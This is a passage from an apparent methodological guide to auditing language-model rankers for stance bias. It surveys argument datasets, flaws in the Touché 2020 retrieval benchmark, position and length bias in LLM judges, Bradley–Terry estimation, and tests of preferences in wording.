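The largest of the usual collections is args.me. *args.me corpus*, by Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues, describes a cleaned version of 382,545 arguments from four debate websites, crawled in mid-2019. Each argument has a title that states a conclusion and a body that gives reasons. Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of Touché 2020*, used the collection to build a test for Touché, a yearly competition for systems that work with arguments. They wrote 50 questions and lost one to an annotation error, leaving 49. Crowdworkers judged how relevant the submitted results were, but not how good the arguments were. The set is therefore suited to testing a whole system, including its retriever, but is little help in deciding whether two opposed arguments are equally good.

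IBM's ranking set is the obvious place to start for quality. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents its 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics. Ten people read each argument, marked its stance, and said yes or no when asked whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. Their agreement was 0.83 on stance and 0.12 on quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

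Averaging over raters makes the scores somewhat more reliable. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten raters into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.59 for all ten together, and an auditor who wanted 0.8 would need nearly 30 raters per argument. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one argument is better than another. When two arguments differed by 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, people who compared them directly preferred the higher-scoring one only 66% of the time, even after the researchers had dropped the pairs those people disagreed on most. When the difference was above 0.75, they always preferred the higher-scoring argument, but fewer than 1% of pairs were that far apart.

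ArgKP links 6,515 of IBM's arguments, on 28 topics, to 243 key points, which are one-sentence summaries that an expert wrote for each side. (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan appear to have measured chatbots' coverage against this list.) Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues found in *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020) that a few key points per topic usually cover the great majority of arguments. An auditor can therefore use the set to check coverage, and can also pick several arguments that make the same point and differ mainly in wording. But the links are imperfect. *Key Point Analysis via Contrastive Learning and Extractive Argument Summarization* (2021) reports that annotators could not agree on a match for 22.8% of the arguments.

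Webis-ArgQuality-20 is smaller, with 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, but it rates the three dimensions separately. Crowdworkers compared 13,952 pairs and chose the better argument on each dimension. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the choices into scores. It gives every argument i a strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

so an argument with twice the strength of its rival should win two comparisons in three. Only one person judged each pair, as Ocampo and colleagues point out, so nobody can calculate how far the raters agreed. In their own test of twelve open models, the best one agreed moderately with the human choices.

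The newest editions of Touché are of limited use for this purpose. The 2023 edition came closest to what an audit needs. *Overview of Touché 2023* (Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues, 2023) describes how assessors labelled 747 web documents on 50 questions separately for relevance, quality and stance. Only one team entered, and the organisers paused the task. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which systems argued against a simulated user, using a supplied set of about 300,000 arguments from some 1,500 debates. Each argument comes with one claim it supports and one it attacks, which conveniently serve as a stance label, though the language model Llama 3.1 wrote some of the attacked claims. The September 2026 programme on Touché's website covers fallacies, causal claims, argument detection and hidden advertisements, but has no task on ranking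 arguments about contested questions.

Auditors of AI search may prefer material closer to what a search engine returns. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) contains 98 questions from the debate site ProCon.org and about 6,500 of the web pages cited there, an average of 16 or 17 per side of each question. *ArgBench* (2026) puts 33 older argument datasets into one format, which saves conversion work but carries over any flaws in the originals.

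### The post that read "Pass"

Touché 2020 became widely known through BEIR, a group of tests for search systems. BM25, a decades-old search formula, counts shared words, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. Neural retrievers, which compare texts by meaning, beat BM25 on most of BEIR, but all of them lost to it on Touché. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*.

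Thakur and colleagues began by reading the results. For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the top result from the retriever DRAGON+ was a post whose title almost repeated the question and whose body was only the word "Pass", because a debater had skipped a turn. Two other retrievers chose a post that only thanked an opponent for the debate. The posts' titles matched the query, and there was almost no other text to dilute the match. The researchers counted a result as an error if it was under about 20 words and either irrelevant or unjudged. By that count, more than half of TAS-B's top ten results were errors, compared with 0.8% of BM25's.

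| Retriever | Errors in first place | Errors in top ten | nDCG@10, original | Short posts removed | New judgements added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 22.4% | 14.6% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 40.8% | 26.5% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 55.1% | 35.9% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
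| TAS-B | 59.2% | 51.6% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

(nDCG@10 adds up the relevance of the first ten results, counts lower places for less, and divides by the best total possible, so 1 is a perfect list.)

The test's second fault was incomplete judging. In 2020 the crowdworkers had judged only the top five results from each submitted ranking, and most of the competing systems retrieved arguments by matching words. The scoring treats an unjudged text as irrelevant, so a neural retriever got no credit for finding a good argument outside those results. Between 60% and 78% of each retriever's top ten results were unjudged.

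Thakur and colleagues fixed both faults. They removed the titles and dropped every post with a body of fewer than 20 words, about a fifth of the collection. This also eliminated 429 existing judgements, of which 382 were "not relevant" and only 16 "highly relevant". They then hired annotators with debating experience to judge 1,064 of the unjudged results. The annotators rated 78% of these relevant, though their agreement was only fair, at 0.31.

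Repairing the data raised all the scores, TAS-B's most of all, but BM25 still scored highest. The gap between TAS-B and BM25 halved, while the gap between CITADEL+ and BM25 grew from 0.028 to 0.082, so bad data explains only part of the original result. A further check suggests that document length also contributed. Joining a document to copies of itself should not make it less relevant, and BM25's scores met this condition in 99.6% of cases, compared with 35.2% for TAS-B.

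For an auditor, the change in order below first place may matter more than which retriever won. TAS-B rose from last on the original data to fourth after the repair, although the retriever itself hadn't changed. A stance audit on the original data could have gone wrong in the same way if one side of a question happened to have more skipped turns or fewer judged posts.

Thakur and colleagues tested retrievers but not the second stage, ranking, where language models have had unimpressive results. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), two small Llama 3.2 models that ordered whole lists scored 0.372 on Touché, while Vicuna 7B and Zephyr 7B scored 0.327 and 0.311. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports scores between 0.205 and 0.267 for reordering BM25's top 40, using the model's internal attention to each text to measure relevance. The set-ups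 differ, so a comparison with BM25's original 0.367 is rough. The models are also small and old, and a ranker still loses points for finding good arguments that were never judged.

The 2023 competition allows a cleaner comparison. The only team to enter used ChatGPT to predict each document's stance and quality, then moved documents without a stance to the bottom and sorted the rest by quality. This raised the list's relevance score from 0.708 to 0.747 and its quality score from 0.766 to 0.815. The organisers' plain word-matching search engine still scored higher, with 0.834 for relevance and 0.831 for quality, because the team had started from a worse set of documents.

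### What the labels leave out

A relevance label records whether a text addresses the question, not which side it takes. A ranking of ten arguments for zoos can therefore earn a perfect score, and tuning a system on such labels gives it no extra reward for including an objection. Labels can also reflect a decision about what is open to debate. One Touché 2020 question is whether human activity is primarily responsible for climate change, and its judging instructions classify arguments that deny climate change as irrelevant. That is defensible for a settled question, but anyone who reuses the labels also adopts that decision, probably without having read the instructions.

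Auditors also need to check what a dataset means by "quality". In Touché 2023 it meant rhetorical quality, which assessors judged by style, sentence structure, typos and profanity, and by whether the text contained an argument at all. A ranker that marked down colloquial writing would pass an audit that used those labels as the standard.

The raters' politics are harder to see. When Gretz and colleagues had people compare arguments directly, they paired only arguments on the same side, "to avoid annotator bias". An auditor testing for stance bias cannot do the same, because the test has to compare arguments across sides. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if nobody compares an argument for zoos with one against, doubling the strength of every argument against zoos changes no predicted result for the same-side comparisons, so the two sides have no common scale.

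Researchers have not measured well how much politics affects judgements of argument quality, and the nearest evidence concerns misinformation. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments and Reduces Partisan Bias* (2021) found that liberals' and conservatives' average ratings correlated at 0.90 for non-political items and 0.69 for political ones. When raters looked at evidence before answering, the correlation for political items rose to about 0.8. By contrast, *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019) found that raters' ideology made almost no difference to how biased they thought an article was, but its articles were not chosen for divisive topics and few of its raters were conservative. Arguments about abortion or immigration probably resemble the political items more than the average news story. Asking raters to set their opinions aside,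 as IBM did, is sensible, but nobody can check whether they did so.

### Where the arguments come from

Arguments on debate websites differ in style from those written elsewhere, so a ranker could perform well on one kind and badly on the other. Debate.org users address an opponent, number their rebuttals and forfeit rounds, which people writing to a newspaper rarely do. The site supplied 338,620 of the 387,740 arguments in a slightly larger version of args.me, according to Ajjour and colleagues. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) offers some variety, with 5,295 arguments from question-and-answer, debate and review forums, all rated on the three dimensions.

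IBM's arguments are artificial in a different way. Contributors had to write one argument for and one against each topic, in 35 to 210 characters, with extra pay for good ones. At least one argument in each pair was therefore not written from conviction. But because the same people wrote both sides, the sides should differ less in style than they do in ordinary debate, and a difference in rank is more likely to come from stance.

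The topics lean towards the United States. Webis' *Dataset Card for the args.me corpus* describes the language as mostly American English, and Touché's organisers chose questions by how many arguments users had posted on the debate sites. This favours topics such as social security over ones such as caste quotas in India. A ranker that is even-handed on American disputes may still be biased on disputes from other countries.

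Models may also have seen the test data during training. The Touché 2020 questions and judgements have been free to download since September 2020, and the organisers gave them to later competitors as training data. A model that reproduces the human ratings on such a set could have memorised them. This is more likely with older collections, and nearly all the collections with good human ratings are old.

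### Arguments written by models

A language model could write new arguments, equal in number and length for each side, on any topic in any country, but it may argue one side better. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 subjective questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They repeated and paraphrased each question and kept the 145 on which every model's answers were consistent. The models then debated each other on both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had originally given.

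A second test suggested the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared single arguments written by the same model, without being told which ones matched that model's own answer. It tended to pick the arguments that did not match. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence. So a model's arguments for its own answer may be weaker or stronger than its arguments for the other side, depending on what the auditor measures.

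The persuasion result in particular may reflect the judge's own bias. When both models argued at the same time, the judge favoured the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever model defended it. If the judge leaned the same way as the debaters, which is plausible for models with similar training, their preferred side would win without better arguments. No human judged any of the debates, so the experiment leaves open whether people would find one side weaker. It still gives enough reason not to assume that the sides are equal, so model-written arguments need human ratings as much as any others do.

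### Building a balanced set

None of the existing collections meets every requirement, so an auditor will usually have to combine old material with new. One workable procedure is this:

1. Choose a few dozen questions, from more than one country if the ranker serves more than one, and record why each counts as contested. Vary which political side answers "yes". Otherwise a ranker that simply likes agreement will look partisan. It helps to run "Should zoos exist?" alongside "Should zoos close?"
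2. Gather arguments by people, from the sort of place where the ranker will work. Remove titles and authors' names, and merge reworded copies. Read anything under 20 words before deleting it, since a few short posts do contain an argument.
3. Have several people label the stance of each argument, and set aside the ones they cannot agree on. This is the easy part.
4. Give the quality ratings to different people, balanced by politics. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) provides a model from research on misleading news: 54 ratings per article, 18 each from liberals, conservatives and everyone else. Rate the three dimensions separately, include comparisons across sides, and publish each group's averages.
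5. Match every argument for with one against that has similar length and similar scores on all three dimensions, in the eyes of both liberals and conservatives. Keep the pairs that divide the two groups and report them separately, because they may be where a ranker's bias is largest.
6. Try the set on two rankers that have no opinions, one that sorts by length and one that uses BM25. If either favours a side, the material is still tilted.
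7. Hold back some recent arguments that have never been online, and compare the results on them with the results on the public ones. A large gap suggests that the model has seen the public material before.

The auditor should also keep the original, unmatched pool to estimate what readers will see. The matched pool is right for detecting stance bias but not for this estimate, because matching removes any real difference in quality between the sides. If opponents of zoos do argue better, only the unmatched pool can show whether the ranker places their arguments higher.

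## Getting a stable ranking out of the model

Suppose a model picks the breeding argument for zoos over the argument about the suffering of tigers. It may pick the other one if it is asked again, if the two texts are swapped, or if the instruction is reworded. An auditor has to know how much the choice depended on the arguments, rather than on chance, the order of the texts or the wording of the instruction, before counting it as evidence of a stance bias.

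### Asking in both orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the model twice, swapping the order of the texts the second time. A model that responds only to the content picks the same argument both times. If the model instead picks whichever text came first, its choices don't show which argument is better.

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four language models summarize 200 Guardian science articles and revise the summaries to similar lengths. Four LLM judges (models used to compare or score texts) then picked the better summary in each pair. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed from 24% of choices (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Random choices would reverse 50% of the time, but DeepSeek strongly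 favored the summary it saw first. In the condition that produced the 53%, it chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for only 1%.

The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek favoured the first summary when the article was above the summaries and the second when it was below them. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. An auditor who moves the question "Should zoos exist?" from the top of the prompt to the bottom may therefore change which argument has the advantage.

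Newer models do much better on some material. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each prompt twice unchanged and then once with the answers swapped, so that they could subtract the changes that repetition alone causes. Their five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed a verdict because of the swap, but all eight "typed decision models" did change verdicts because of it. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, which makes them tempting for anyone with millions of posts to rank.

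These results don't show that position bias is solved for large models. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was known to be better, whereas Zarei and colleagues used older judges and compared summaries that were nearly interchangeable. Either difference could explain the gap between their results. An auditor's matched pairs resemble the summaries, because the auditor has deliberately removed the difference in quality that would otherwise decide the ranking.

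The size of the effect also varies a lot between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 comparisons of summaries, and on 794 of them it chose the second text both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent answers on 142 comparisons and chose the second text both times on 68 of them.

Auditors should be careful with measures that report only the average lean, because a judge that sometimes favours the first text and sometimes the second can score near zero and still be unreliable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses such a measure, the share of wins that go to the first text minus one half, and its 21 judges range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. With the article below the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b favoured the first summary on 11% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs and the second on 12%. Its average lean was about 0.005,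 although it reversed almost a quarter of its choices.

Telling the model to be fair does not reliably prevent position bias. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which eight models picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. Replacing the letters with neutral labels reduced the preference by four to seven points but often did not remove it.

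After swapping, an auditor might keep only the choices that stayed the same and call the rest ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on a test in which one answer is clearly better, because it threw out correct choices along with the unstable ones.

### From choices to strengths

A statistical model can use all the choices, including the inconsistent ones. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *DIAL* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The formula behind the scores in Webis-ArgQuality-20 is easier to extend in logarithms. If θ is the logarithm of an argument's strength γ, then

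log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

This is better than counting wins when arguments face different opponents. If "suffering" beats breeding and research while "rights" beats access and jobs, each has two wins. Bradley–Terry would put "suffering" higher if other comparisons showed that breeding and research are the stronger opponents. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the model over average win rates for this kind of work, with an extra term for order. Calling that term κ gives

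log-odds that i wins when it comes first = θᵢ − θⱼ + κ

log-odds that i wins when it comes second = θᵢ − θⱼ − κ

Position pushes the two results in opposite directions, so half their sum is the preference and half their difference is the position effect.

Take two arguments, A and B. A wins 70% of trials when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The logits are 0.847 and −0.405, so:

- preference for A = (0.847 − 0.405) / 2 = 0.221, which converts back to a probability of about 55%
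- position effect = (0.847 + 0.405) / 2 = 0.626

Two equally strong arguments would have a preference of 0, and whichever came first would win about 65% of the time. In this example, position affected the result nearly three times as much as the arguments did. An auditor who always put A first would have reported a strong preference for A.

The logarithms matter when a win rate is close to 0% or 100%. A plain average of 70% and 40% also gives 55%. But if A won 99% of trials when shown first and 60% when shown second, the plain average would be just under 80%, while the model's estimate would be 92%.

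The 55% is also uncertain. If each percentage came from 100 independent trials, the 95% interval for the preference would run from about 48% to 63%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The auditor would need roughly 175 trials in each order to exclude 50%.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a quick check for models that output a probability along with their choice. The probability that A wins when A comes first and the probability that B wins when B comes first should add up to 1. In the example, these probabilities are 70% and 60%, which add up to 1.3.

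A weakness of the position term is that a single κ applies the same position effect to every pair. In one of Zarei and colleagues' conditions, GPT-5-mini reversed 20% of its choices about which summary was more informative and none about which was more fluent, partly because it usually called fluency a tie. Estimating κ separately for each model, prompt and dimension of quality is safer.

### When the model ranks the whole list

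An auditor can test both orders of two texts, but ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so an auditor of a listwise ranker can test only a sample. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small models lists of films or books, shuffled each list 20 times, and compared the resulting rankings. They read each ranking from the model's internal probabilities, not from generated text, so only the shuffling could change the ranking.

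They measured consistency with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films. The third column shows the share of pairs that two of the model's rankings put in the same order, calculated from τ.

| Method | τ between shuffles | Pairs in the same order | Model runs per list |
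| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank once | 0.64 | 82% | 1 |
| Average the rankings from three shuffles | 0.75 | 87% | 3 |
| Pick the top item, remove it, reshuffle, repeat | 0.83 | 91% | 25 |
| Correct for measured position bias (STELLA) | 0.12 | 56% | up to 10, plus calibration |

STELLA first estimates how a text's place in the prompt affects its chance of being picked, then uses the estimate to correct the ranking. After the correction, a film's place in the prompt no longer had much effect on its average chance of reaching the top five. STELLA also put a relevant film in the top five more often than the other methods did. But it produced the least consistent rankings of any method, for every model and on both datasets.

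A ranker can show no position bias on average and still have meaningless preferences. For example, if it ignores its input and orders the list at random, an argument has the same chance of being ranked first wherever it appears in the prompt. An auditor therefore has to check whether the same arguments win each time the input is shuffled, as well as whether every starting position does equally well.

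Bito and colleagues tested small models on films and books. Large models may rank arguments more consistently, but the two checks are distinct for models of any size.

Giving every model the same order is no substitute for repeated shuffling, either. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, gave three models the same eight news articles on each of 345 topics. This is good practice for any audit, because differences between the rankings could not come from the retriever. They also shuffled the articles once per topic and used the same order for all three models, which they describe as controlling for position bias. This removes differences in input, but a model that favours early texts will still disagree with one that favours late texts, for reasons unrelated to the articles.

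Padolsey recommends scoring each argument separately, which avoids effects from the order of the arguments. Other context can still affect the score. One of his models gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, and 4 when it scored several qualities at once.

### How closely models match people

A model can rank arguments consistently and still produce a ranking very different from human readers' rankings. Ocampo and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model judged every pair in Webis-ArgQuality-20 three times with each of three prompt styles. The researchers took the majority answer and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking.

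Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt did best. Its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.477 (Spearman), 0.473 (Pearson) and 0.327 (Kendall), where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On individual pairs, it reached a kappa, or agreement score, of 0.493.

That kappa makes the model look better than it is. Random answers normally have a kappa of about 0, but in this study they scored 0.286, and always answering "A" scored about 0.43. Llama-70B chose the same answer as the human on 53% of pairs, compared with 47% for always answering "A". The rank correlations are the better evidence, since always answering "A" reached a Spearman correlation of only 0.12.

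A correlation of just under 0.5 may be better than it looks. The two halves of Gretz and colleagues' panel of raters correlated at only 0.42, although that panel rated different arguments on a different question. People agree too little about argument quality for any model to match them closely. The models are also old, with none released after early 2025.

In Ocampo and colleagues' study, the least stable model, Mistral-22B, gave the same answer in all three runs on only 35% of pairs. It gave two different answers on another 57%, and three different answers (A, B and tie) on 7.75%. The study describes the models as stable, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, but that figure counts only the pairs with three different answers. Most of the other models were far steadier than Mistral-22B, and several never changed an answer.

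*Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, an earlier study by Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B rank the arguments in whole debates. It used the text of 19 online debates, with about 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The study compared the models' rankings with those from a formula, not with human judgement. The formula gives every argument the same starting score, then raises it for supporting arguments and lowers it for attacking ones, with strong attackers lowering it more than weak ones.

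With a plain instruction, the models' rankings of the online debates barely correlated with the formula, at 0.11. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised this to 0.46. Length and position both mattered under the plain instruction:

| Quarter of the arguments | Correlation by length, shortest to longest | Correlation by position, earliest to latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.42 | 0.18 |
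| Second | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Fourth | 0.24 | 0.19 |

These numbers show where the models came closest to the formula, not which arguments they ranked higher, so they are not evidence of a bias towards short or early arguments. The figures are also noisy, because a quarter of a 13-argument debate is only about three arguments. The more elaborate prompt removed most of the differences by length and some of those by position.

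Sanayei and colleagues also shuffled the debates without changing which arguments supported or attacked which. Llama 3 70B's best correlation on the online debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a reply is harder to follow when it no longer comes after the remark it answers. That reason doesn't apply to arguments written independently, as in most candidate pools.

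### Stable and still biased

Repeating a question averages out random variation but doesn't remove a systematic bias. Olmo2-7B, one of the smaller models Ocampo and colleagues tested, gave the same answer in all three runs on every pair, but its rankings had almost no relation to the human ones. Depending on the prompt and the dimension of quality, it chose the second argument in 67% to 94% of pairs, whereas people chose the first and second about equally often.

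Swapping the order would have exposed Olmo2-7B. It cannot expose a bias that is attached to the text, because an argument against zoos is still against zoos in second place. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of a text from a judge's liking for one of its fixed features. They studied presentation, such as how elaborate an answer is, but the algebra is the same for stance. Let x be 1 for arguments in favour of zoos and 0 for arguments against, and let c be the model's bias towards the side in favour:

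log-odds that i wins when it comes first = θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

If we add some amount to the quality of every argument in favour and subtract the same amount from c, every predicted choice stays the same. Suppose that in the worked example A is for zoos and B is against. The choices then fit three explanations of the 0.221 preference equally well. A could be better by 0.221 with no model bias, the arguments could be equally good with a model bias of 0.221, or A could be worse by 0.279 with a model bias of 0.5.

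Across 48 sets of verdicts from real models, Xu and colleagues found that the comparisons gave no information about how to divide the result between quality and bias, even when they collected 26 times as many. An auditor can separate the position effect from quality only because the same text can be put in both positions.

The missing information has to come from outside the comparisons. One source is a set of trusted human ratings. Another is a pair of texts with the same content, such as the formal and colloquial versions of the tiger argument, so that quality stays fixed while the feature changes. This works well for style but is much harder for stance, because reversing an argument's stance changes its content. A test for stance bias therefore relies heavily on human ratings of quality.

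### How much to run, and what to report

There is no agreed standard for the number of runs, but the measurements give some guidance. Every pair should be run in both orders. For whole lists, the 20 shuffles that Bito and colleagues used are a sensible minimum.

Auditors should spend more of their budget on testing prompt wording than they usually do. Zarei and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether the judge could answer "Equal". Among pairs where a judge picked a winner under both prompts, the winner changed in 10% to 24% of cases. An auditor should write at least three reasonable wordings in advance and report the results for each. A gap between the two sides of the zoo question should not count as a finding if it is smaller than the difference in results between two wordings of the same instruction.

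Repeats matter more for some models than for others. When Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its choices from one run to the next and GPT-5-mini about 12%. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not make GPT-OSS-120b repeatable, because it still samples while it reasons. Overall reversal rates were much steadier than individual choices, moving by less than six points between runs. Running a quarter of the material three times is therefore probably enough to measure this noise, and any money left over is better spent on new pairs. For 200 matched pairs, two orders and three wordings take 1,200 runs, and repeating 50 pairs twice more adds 600.

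A pair judged in both orders can end in four ways, so a single percentage is not enough to explain ties. The table shows how GPT-5-mini's results changed under three of Zarei and colleagues' methods, with the article placed above the summaries.

| Method | Same winner in both orders | Winner reversed | "Equal" in one order only | "Equal" in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must choose a winner | 73% | 27% | – | – |
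| May answer "Equal" | 48% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| May answer "Equal", and judges each quality separately after writing notes | 15% | 3% | 15% | 67% |

Offering "Equal" as an answer halved the reversals, but total disagreement between the two orders rose from 27% to 39%, because the model often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. The last method is the most consistent, mainly because it rarely picks a winner. Any of the three methods is defensible, but reporting only the reversal rate would make the last (3.4%) look about eight times as good as the first (27.1%).

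Some studies, such as *WARP* (2026), record reversals as ties. This is cautious, but it doesn't distinguish a model that rates two arguments as equally good from one that picks whichever comes first. Auditors who do this should also publish the counts for all four outcomes.

Refusals are rare in ordinary tests, and Lukassen and colleagues counted them and left them out. On contested questions they could be more common and fall unevenly, for instance if a model declined to score arguments against immigration but not arguments for it. Leaving them out would then hide the bias the audit is meant to detect. The auditor should count refusals by question and, where the model scores arguments one at a time, by side. The auditor should also calculate the result twice, giving every refused pair first to one side and then to the other. If a model refuses 20 of 200 pairs and picks the argument for zoos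 in 99 of the remaining 180, it picks that side 55% of the time. With the refusals included, the figure could be anywhere from 49.5% to 59.5%.

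## Testing for preferences in wording, dialect and authorship

An auditor can test for a style preference by changing how an argument is written but not its content. If the formal version of an objection to zoos ranks third against nine rival arguments and the colloquial version ranks seventh against the same nine, the wording affected the ranking.

How far such a preference tilts a list depends on how differently the two sides write. Suppose a ranker picks formal writing over equally good informal writing 60% of the time, and that 80% of zoo supporters but only 30% of opponents write formally. Now pair a random supporter with a random opponent. The supporter is the only formal writer in 56% of pairs and the opponent in 6%. In the other 38% they write alike, and each wins half the time. Supporters then win

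(0.56 × 60%) + (0.06 × 40%) + (0.38 × 50%) = 55%

of all pairs, although the ranker has no stance bias.

### One argument in four versions

The table shows an invented objection to zoos in a plain version and three rewrites.

| Version | Text | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Many tigers in zoos pace the same path for hours. Pacing like this is a sign of stress. Zoos should not keep tigers. | 23 |
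| Formal | Numerous tigers in zoological collections traverse an identical route for hours. Such behaviour is indicative of stress. Zoological institutions should therefore refrain from keeping the species. | 26 |
| Emotional | Hour after hour, tiger after tiger treads the same miserable path around its cage. That is what stress looks like. How can any zoo keep doing this to them? | 29 |
| Heavily referenced | Two studies and a review report that many tigers in zoos pace the same path for hours. A veterinary textbook lists pacing like this as a sign of stress. Zoos should not keep tigers. | 34 |

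Before any of these versions go to the ranker, several people should confirm that the content is the same and that the intended feature has changed. The emotional version would probably fail this check because it adds that the tigers are in cages and turns the conclusion into a question.

The referenced version changes more than style, because it adds the claim that published work supports the argument. An auditor should test it once with real sources and once with invented ones, because only the real ones deserve any credit. It is also about 50% longer than the plain version. A control version with eleven words of harmless padding would show whether the references or the extra length affected the ranking.

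Using a language model to do the rewriting saves auditors work, but it can change what a text argues. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured how the stance of human-written posts changed when Google's Gemma 3 12B "improved" them. The edits shifted the average stance towards "in favour" on every topic tested except atheism, where the shift went the other way. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote without one.

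If a model rewrites a human's argument in a different tone, the new version differs from the original in both tone and authorship. The same model should therefore also reword the original without changing its tone, so that both versions being compared are machine-written.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge each comparison three times, twice with the original texts and once with one text edited, to separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation between runs. The consistency rate is the share of choices that stay the same without an edit, and the robustness rate is the share that stay the same after one. If a judge scores 97% on consistency and 90% on robustness, the edit accounts for roughly seven percentage points. A high robustness rate is desirable only if the edit did not change the text's quality, which is why the human check comes first.

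### Length and layout

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors tended to get better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made the models' judgements more accurate, especially about facts, but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

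Some newer models hardly react to extra length. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) measured how often models made the right recommendation in a paper-reviewing task, before and after an edit that added length. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 87.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 87%, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each gained a point. However, this task had right answers. A weak preference for longer texts can more easily decide the result when two arguments are about equally good.

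Retrievers can instead favor shorter texts, as with those that put nearly empty debate posts first. An auditor should therefore test shorter versions as well as longer ones, and test the retriever separately from the ranker.

Ye and colleagues test for twelve biases, but none concerns layout, which is the easiest feature to change on its own. A script can break a paragraph into bullet points without altering a word, so nobody needs to check that the content is unchanged.

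### Persuasive wording

The best-known early result is that style has little effect on which text a model favors. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a dataset, ConflictingQA, from questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer" and real web pages that answer yes or no. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and asked for a yes-or-no answer based only on those texts. They tested each paragraph against at least five from the other side, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of these tests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

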